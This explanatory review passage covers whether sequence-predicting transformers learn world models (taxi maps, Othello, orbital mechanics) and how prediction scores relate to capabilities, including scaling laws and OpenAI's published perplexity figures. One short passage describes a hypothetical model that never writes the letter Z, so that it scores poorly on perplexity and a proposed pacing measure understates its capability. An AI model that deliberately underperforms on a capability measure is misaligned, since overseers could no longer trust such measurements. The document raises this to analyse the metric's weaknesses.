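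According to Beckmann and colleagues, the network represents the map well but sometimes loses track of the taxi's position. It represents thousands of intersections with overlapping patterns of activity, and the pattern for the current position weakens on long rides that are still far from their destination. Such rides were rare in training, where the start was typically nine moves from the destination. In the map-drawing test, the median distance was 32 moves. When the current position's pattern is weak, the pattern for another intersection can take over, and a move that is legal there may be illegal at the taxi's real position. These errors are systematic, which may be why random errors did not produce the same impossible map.

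To test this explanation, the researchers strengthened the correct position after every move:

| Test of the random-walk network | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Rides with no illegal move | 91.5% | 97.3% |
| Success with adversarial detours | 63.1% | 71.9% |
| Compression score | 0.52 | 0.69 |

The change removed about two thirds of the rides with illegal moves, but only about a quarter of the detour failures and a third of the shortfall in compression. Losing track of position therefore explains part of the network's poor behaviour. The rest could have other causes, or the correction may be too crude, since it adds a fixed pattern at a single layer.

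The defence doesn't extend to the networks that learned from shortest routes. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 13 to 17 per cent of intersections in those networks, and found little trace of the streets connecting them. The training data probably explain the difference, because shortest routes show only the useful turns at each intersection, while random walks show many of the legal ones.

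The results for Othello were similar. Vafa and colleagues found that a network trained on random games did well on compression and distinction, while one trained on championship games did badly and failed as soon as the researchers forced detours. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) explains the problem for chess. In games between strong players, bad moves are almost as rare as illegal ones, so a network that learns only to predict the next move cannot distinguish them.

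### Orbits without Newton's law

Johannes Kepler could predict the planets' positions from the shapes of their orbits, but Isaac Newton's law of gravitation also explained other kinds of motion. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts orbits would learn Newton's law. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions with an R² above 0.9999, even for solar systems it had not seen.

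The researchers then fine-tuned the network, meaning they trained it further on a small number of examples of a new task. They reasoned that a network that had learned Newtonian mechanics should use it to generalise from few examples. Given 1 per cent of the true forces in our solar system, the network predicted the others poorly. The team also fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and searched for a formula that fitted its predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to the two masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and three of the formulas did not include distance. A comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the correct law every time.

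That comparison is not entirely fair, because a planet's path barely depends on its own mass. A pebble in Earth's orbit would move as Earth does, but the Sun's pull on it would be far weaker. The sequences therefore contained almost no information about the planets' masses, which the comparison model received directly. Without them, even a perfect predictor of orbits could have got the strength of the forces wrong. But it should have been able to learn that the force on each planet weakens with distance, so the missing masses do not explain the strange formulas.

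The data also made Kepler's approach easier than Newton's. The researchers rounded positions to steps of about 0.014 times the distance from Earth to the Sun. In weekly observations, the Sun's gravity changes Earth's movement from one week to the next by about 0.015 times that distance, or roughly one step. Three successive positions therefore reveal little about the force, while a fit to a longer stretch of the orbit predicts the next position well. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) examined why the network had not learned gravitational forces, a question the original study had left open.

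The same team fine-tuned Othello networks on small data sets in which the answer depended only on the board. They scored each network on whether it gave the same answer after different games that led to the same board, and on whether it gave different answers for different boards. A perfect score on either measure is 1. For the transformer, earlier training on Othello left the first score at 0.70 and lowered the second from 0.84 to 0.62. In four other kinds of network, it raised the first score and lowered the second.

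The networks seemed to group boards by their legal moves. When the team fine-tuned one network to predict the whole board, it often got some squares wrong but produced a board with exactly the same legal moves as the real board.

### Where the findings conflict

The two teams disagree mainly about the random-walk taxi network. They agree that it sometimes produces illegal routes and handles detours imperfectly. It has not recovered the map by the 2024 definition, which requires a network to accept every legal route and no others. But the claim that its internal map is incoherent is about more than its behaviour, and the evidence from its activations counts strongly against that claim.

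The compression test alone cannot answer that question. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes that led to the same place. In every pair, including the 94 that failed the test, they could read the correct intersection from the activations after both routes. When they lengthened the continuations, the compression score fell from 0.98 to 0.17, although the position at the start of the continuation was still almost always correct. The score therefore also measures how well the network tracks its position later in the ride.

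The Othello results are compatible because they concern different uses of the board. Editing the board changes the predicted moves, so the network uses it for the task it learned in training. Fine-tuning tests whether the network will also use the board for a new task after only a few examples. Nanda and colleagues' probes needed around 100,000 training samples to find the board accurately. A few examples may not distinguish the board from a cruder feature, such as the legal moves, that fits them nearly as well.

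Beckmann and colleagues found a similar grouping by legal moves in the random-walk taxi network. At 91 per cent of intersections, the network's activity was most similar to the average for intersections with the same legal moves. Yet the network could also tell individual intersections apart, so grouping states this way doesn't show that a network has failed to represent them separately. The grouping also made illegal moves less likely when the network mistook one intersection for another, because a move that was legal at the mistaken intersection was often legal at the real one.

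The orbit study concerns a different kind of knowledge. A predictor needs to know the current board or street position to continue the sequence correctly. It does not need the law of gravitation to calculate the next position in an orbit, because Kepler's ellipses also work. Success on Othello therefore gives little reason to expect a network to find Newton's law, and failure to find it does not undermine the Othello results. That failure is evidence against the expectation that accurate prediction alone will lead a network to the explanation a physicist would choose.

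### From artificial sources to natural language

The Othello and taxi experiments bear on Bender and Koller's argument about form and meaning, because the networks received only symbols and still built a usable representation of something the symbols described. But each network learned about one small, fixed world from a very large amount of data. The random-walk taxi network had 4.7 billion training tokens for 4,580 intersections, or about a million tokens for each. Most facts about people and places appear far less often than that in ordinary text.

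People also choose their words for a purpose, as championship players choose their moves and drivers choose short routes. The networks trained on purposeful sequences had much weaker internal models than those trained on random ones, so the best results on artificial data may overstate what a network learns from English. However, unlike a list of directions, English describes the same facts in many ways and includes mistakes, corrections and explanations.

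Belief states are harder to test in language. Shai and colleagues used sources with three to five hidden states and two or three symbols, while a language model may have a vocabulary of over 50,000 tokens. They expect that a network could hold the belief states of natural language only in compressed form, because a complete set of probabilities would need more numbers than the network's layers contain.

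Some recent experiments come closer to real text. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026), one language model wrote documents influenced by a hidden variable with eight states, and another learned to predict them. The second model was never given the variable, but a linear map could read a noisy version of the correct beliefs about it from the model's activations. For a control model trained on text where the eight states appeared equally often but not in their usual order, R² was about 0.08 lower. The researchers attribute this difference to what the main model had learned about how one state follows another.

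*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) gave existing language models sequences from sources with hidden states and compared the models' activations with those expected from a predictor that uses only the most recent tokens. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) found that a model's beliefs about an average and a spread formed smooth curves in its activations. Researchers could also change a chosen belief by editing the activations, and edits that followed the curves had fewer side effects than edits along a straight line.

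Behavioural tests of language models have given less favourable results. Vafa and colleagues gave several models puzzles about the seating order of three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had enough clues for a single answer. But when two sets of clues left the same seating orders possible, it often gave different answers about which further statements were allowed, and its compression score was only 0.21. GPT-4 had further training after learning to predict text, so its failures do not show the limits of prediction alone.

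In all these tests, researchers chose the variable in advance, so a successful test supports a claim about only that variable, in the kind of text tested.

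## Prediction scores and abilities of large language models

Developers of large language models measure how well their models predict text, and testers measure how well the same models answer questions, write programs and solve mathematical problems. Comparing these results can show whether models that predict better are also better at these tasks. The comparison covers the models people actually use, but it reveals little about what goes on inside them.

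### Scaling laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers of many sizes on web text and found that cross-entropy falls along a smooth curve as the models grow. With plenty of text and computing power, the curve is roughly

L = (C/N)^0.076

where L is the cross-entropy in nats per token, N is the number of parameters and C is a constant. Doubling the number of parameters multiplies L by 2^−0.076, or 0.95. Developers can therefore fit the curve to small models and forecast the score of a large one before they pay to train it.

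The formula approaches zero as models grow, so it must fail at some size unless text is perfectly predictable. The team expected the curve to level off and guessed, with wide uncertainty, that this might happen near 1.7 nats per token.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put the levelling-off into the formula. They trained over 400 models, with up to 16 billion parameters, and fitted

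L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

where D is the number of training tokens, A is 406.4, B is 410.7 and E is 1.69. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as it trains on more text. E is what would remain with unlimited parameters and unlimited text. For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.94 nats per token.

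### Why 1.69 nats is not the entropy of text

At four characters per token, the constant of 1.69 nats per token is 0.61 bits per character, close to both Shannon's lower bound and the best recent scores on news. The constant comes from extending a curve far beyond the largest model in the experiment, so it may not equal the entropy of English. Unlike a measured cross-entropy, it is not an upper bound on the entropy, because no predictor has achieved it.

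The data also leave the constant loosely determined. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered data points from a graph in the original paper and fitted the same formula again. Their version gives almost the same total for Chinchilla but divides it differently:

| Fit | Constant | Term for model size | Term for training text | Total (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
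| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |

By the first fit, Chinchilla was 0.25 nats above the floor, and by the second only 0.16.

Even if the constant were exact, it would apply only to one type of network and one collection of text. Hoffmann and colleagues used a mixture of web pages, books, news and computer code, and their models used at most 2,048 tokens of context. Another type of network might level off at a lower value. Similarly, in the 2018 study of recurrent networks, three kinds of predictor had three different limits on the same web news.

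### Thirty-one models and twelve benchmarks

Scaling laws forecast a model's prediction scores, but they don't forecast its abilities. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examined how the two are related by comparing 31 publicly available base models on 12 benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions. For each area of ability, the researchers also measured bits per character on related text, using recent material that the models were less likely to have trained on.

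| Ability | Text to predict | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and common sense | 131 million characters of web pages | 5 |
| Programming | 98 million characters, mainly Python code | 3 |
| Mathematical reasoning | 101 million characters of mathematics papers | 4 |

They gave every model the same context, 1,900 tokens, because a longer context would have improved prediction without helping on the short benchmark questions.

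Average benchmark scores rose almost in a straight line as bits per character fell. The correlation was −0.93 overall and about −0.95 within each area, where −1 would be a perfect line. Models' average scores typically differed from the overall line by 3.1 percentage points, not much more than rewording the questions can change a score. Two models with unusual architectures fell close to the line for programming.

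Huang and colleagues called this relationship a universal principle, which goes beyond their evidence. Only 19 of the models were general-purpose and tested on all the benchmarks, and they came from nine families. Models in a family usually share training data and design, so the 19 results are not independent. The team also left out poorly trained models, whose scores are mostly noise. Benchmark scores also cannot exceed 100 per cent, however far bits per character fall. On one common-sense benchmark, the average had already passed 80 per cent, and the correlation was weaker, at −0.88. The straight line probably describes the middle of a curve that flattens at both ends.

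A tester could use this correlation to estimate a new base model's average score to within a few points from its predictions alone, provided developers had trained it in much the same way as the models already tested. But the correlation doesn't establish that better prediction causes greater ability, since developers who spend more on computing and choose their data more carefully may improve both at once. The correlation also doesn't show how a model answers a question, so it is consistent with the argument that prediction requires understanding but doesn't confirm it.

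Some models scored higher than their predictions would suggest. Huang and colleagues found signs that the Qwen models had trained on material from two mathematics benchmarks, including test questions from one of them, and left these models out when fitting the line for mathematics. This gave them a reason other than poor fit to exclude the models, but doing so also removed points far from the line. DeepSeek's programming models also scored above the line, and the team suspected similar training but could not confirm it. Training on a benchmark can raise a model's score on it with little effect on how well the model predicts other text.

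### The choice of text

The correlation was much weaker when the text did not match the ability, as when Huang and colleagues compared mathematics scores with predictions of ordinary web pages. Scores on a test in which models solved mathematical problems by writing programs correlated more closely with prediction of a mixture of code and mathematics papers than with prediction of either alone. A single prediction score therefore measures something narrower than general ability. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) made a similar point in *Paloma* about the usual practice of reporting one perplexity for a large mixed collection, and built a test that scores models separately on 546 domains of English and code.

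A model may also predict a text well because its training data happened to resemble it. For this reason, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, compared models trained on different data by their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks instead of their cross-entropy on a fixed text. They trained small models on combinations of public data sets and model designs from 2019 to 2025. At the largest scale they tried, the improvement in data was equivalent to a 12-fold increase in computing power, and the improvement in design to a 3.7-fold increase. Because they varied data and design separately, they could measure the gain from each, which is not possible by comparing finished models.

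### OpenAI's scores on its own code

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the prediction scores of the company's base models in November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that most techniques in modern AI harness an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large amount of data. He proposed log-perplexity (the cross-entropy per token) as a measure developers could share, and as one basis for limits they would agree not to cross until they can better understand and monitor their models.

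The test text is a fixed set of code from OpenAI's own codebase that was kept out of the training data. The first column of numbers below comes from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the other columns are calculated from it. The last column is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the correct tokens.

| Model | Log-perplexity (nats per token) | Perplexity | Mean probability of the correct token |
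|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Level at which Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% |

In *gw's Shortform*, the blogger gw (2026) guesses that the third model was GPT-6.2 Astra or a model with the same pretraining, and that it solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow that had been open for generations. If so, GPT-4 scores 0.15 nats per token worse than a model that can solve this problem. A small average difference can include large gains on a few difficult tokens, such as those that depend on following an argument.

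People linked these abilities to the scores only afterwards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level. Pachocki's expectation for scores of 0.68 to 0.70 is a prediction, but "transformative" is too vague to test precisely.

### Why these scores differ from bits per letter

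The range from 0.68 to 0.70 nats includes one bit, which is about 0.693 nats. The match with Shannon's one bit per letter is a coincidence, because OpenAI's figure is per token and describes computer code. Code repeats the same names, brackets and standard phrases, so many of its tokens are nearly certain. GPT-3.5's 0.99 nats on code therefore doesn't show that it predicts English better than Chinchilla, for which the scaling formula gives 1.94 nats on mixed text.

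Converting the scores to bits per character requires the average token length in that code. A score of 0.76 nats per token would be 0.37 bits per character if tokens averaged three characters, and 0.22 if they averaged five. Either figure would apply only to one company's programs.

Nobody knows the entropy of this code either. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) reports that Pachocki lists this among the difficulties with his proposal. A model at 0.76 would have little left to gain if the entropy were 0.70, but if it were 0.30, most of the model's surprisal would still come from its own errors.

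### The break in early 2026

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), Cotra, Denain and Cunningham of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined how 13 of OpenAI's scores changed over time. "Loss" is another name for cross-entropy. They fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 per year before that date and by 0.156 per year after it, about seven times as fast.

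The first line smooths out uneven changes. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 alone differ by 0.08, about as much as the line falls from 2022 to early 2026. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 then differed little from GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. The main exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model.

Steady growth in models and data would not produce such a break. In the formula from Hoffmann and colleagues, increasing both parameters and training text tenfold removes about half of the loss above the constant term. The next tenfold increase removes about half of the remainder, so the loss falls less with each step. A sudden acceleration requires a jump in scale, better training methods, or training data that more closely resembles the test text.

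Mowshowitz takes the figures as further evidence that AI progress is accelerating and will probably keep accelerating. Gw thinks OpenAI was catching up after failing to scale up pretraining for two years, and that it released the accumulated improvements together around March 2026 in a model code-named Spud. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described Spud as the result of two years of research. Since 2022, the two fitted lines have fallen by an average of a little under 0.05 a year. If gw is right, the fall should slow once OpenAI has used up the delayed improvements. The flat scores between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 fit this explanation well, but they don't rule out a lasting acceleration that began at the same time.

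The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested instead that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, because OpenAI acknowledges that the held-out sample is small. He also reports a concern that the chart may not correct for OpenAI's change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokens covered 5 per cent more characters of code on average, a model that predicted as well as GPT-4 would score 0.96 instead of 0.91. An uncorrected change could therefore have hidden progress in 2024 and made the curve look too flat, but it could not explain a fall that began two years later unless the tokenizer changed again.

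Newer models may also have trained on more code, which would lower their scores on code without making them better at predicting other text. Ivanov examined this objection, which he links to a post by Ord, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. He measured the perplexity of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on web text, code and a miscellaneous collection. The three measures correlated strongly, and his main result hardly changed with the measure used. This weakens the objection, but individual data sets agreed less well than the mixtures, and OpenAI's test uses a single source.

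### Equal prediction scores, unequal abilities

*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly equal pretraining losses but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earned high scores. This taught o3 to work through a problem at length before answering. The difference between the two models is hard to reconcile with the common belief, cited by Huang and colleagues, that a model acquires its intelligence in pretraining and keeps it relatively unchanged afterwards.

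Base-model perplexity is not designed to measure this kind of gain. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling study and is now chief science officer at Anthropic, published the company's falling loss curve in December 2026. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) says that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but does not depend on reinforcement learning. According to Pachocki, writing out a chain of reasoning can help a model solve a problem but doesn't lower perplexity either. Testers cannot simply score the finished model instead because, as Huang and colleagues point out, later training adapts a model to questions and answers, so it no longer serves as a general predictor of text.

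Perplexity can also make a model look less capable than it is. Larsen and colleagues imagine a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any text containing that letter, so its perplexity on such text is infinite, even though it can still do almost everything else. This trick would be obvious, but a company that wanted its model to score poorly might find subtler ones.

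Models' prediction scores and abilities also improved at different times. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist describes how the best models began improving twice as fast on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. The change happened in mid-to-late 2024, around the arrival of reasoning models, and came mainly from OpenAI. Yet OpenAI's prediction scores were nearly flat between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and fell quickly only in 2026. Anthropic's models began improving faster on the index in late 2025.

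Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, however, reports no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a test that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. It also cautions that several changes came within a few months of each other: more reinforcement learning, more computing power at the time of use, and models that write out their reasoning. The evidence therefore doesn't show that any one of them caused the whole gain.

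### Progress at fixed perplexity

Ivanov estimated how much models improve when their prediction scores stay the same. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. For each one, he measured the log-perplexity of the base model on text newer than its training data and adjusted for differences in vocabulary. He then fitted

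index score = a + b × log-perplexity + c × release date

The formula accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in index scores (R² = 0.90). The number c is the yearly gain for models whose base models predict equally well. Ivanov compared it with the yearly gain of the best open-weight models overall.

| Comparison | Index points a year | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Models with equally good base models | 6.9 | 4.8–9.0 (95%) |
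| Best open-weight models at each date | 13.3 | 11.6–14.9 (90%) |

The first rate is 52 per cent of the second, with a 95 per cent interval from 35 to 75 per cent. On these figures, about half of recent progress could have happened without improvement in prediction. Ivanov concludes that a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of AI progress, if the result also holds for the leading companies' closed models. He considers that far from certain.

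The 52 per cent is only a rough division between pretraining and later training. One rate describes all 19 models and the other only the record-setters, so the two need not add up exactly. Progress at fixed perplexity also includes gains from longer reasoning at the time of use and any benefit of pretraining that isn't reflected in perplexity on the test text. On the other hand, developers with the best base models may also have the best later training, in which case some of the gains from that training would be counted as gains from prediction.

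Ivanov included only reasoning models, so his estimate also leaves out the largest single change, the step from ordinary models to reasoning ones. GPT-4o and o3 came out 11 months apart. At 6.9 points a year, two models with equal perplexity released that far apart would differ by about 6 points, but GPT-4o and o3 differ by 22. If both scores come from the same index, as their size suggests, later training made a far larger difference in those months than in the period Ivanov studied.

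Raschka (2026) writes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that pretraining gives a model its knowledge, later training lets it use that knowledge, and the surrounding software lets it apply the knowledge to tasks. If that is right, the effects of the three multiply instead of adding up. Reinforcement learning can strengthen a good solution only if the model sometimes produces one, and a better base model may do so more often. Ivanov's formula, by contrast, adds the same number of points to every base model for a year of other improvements. Larsen and colleagues think it is unclear how far later training can go without better base models. Developers could find out by giving identical later training to several base models with different perplexities and measuring how much each gains.
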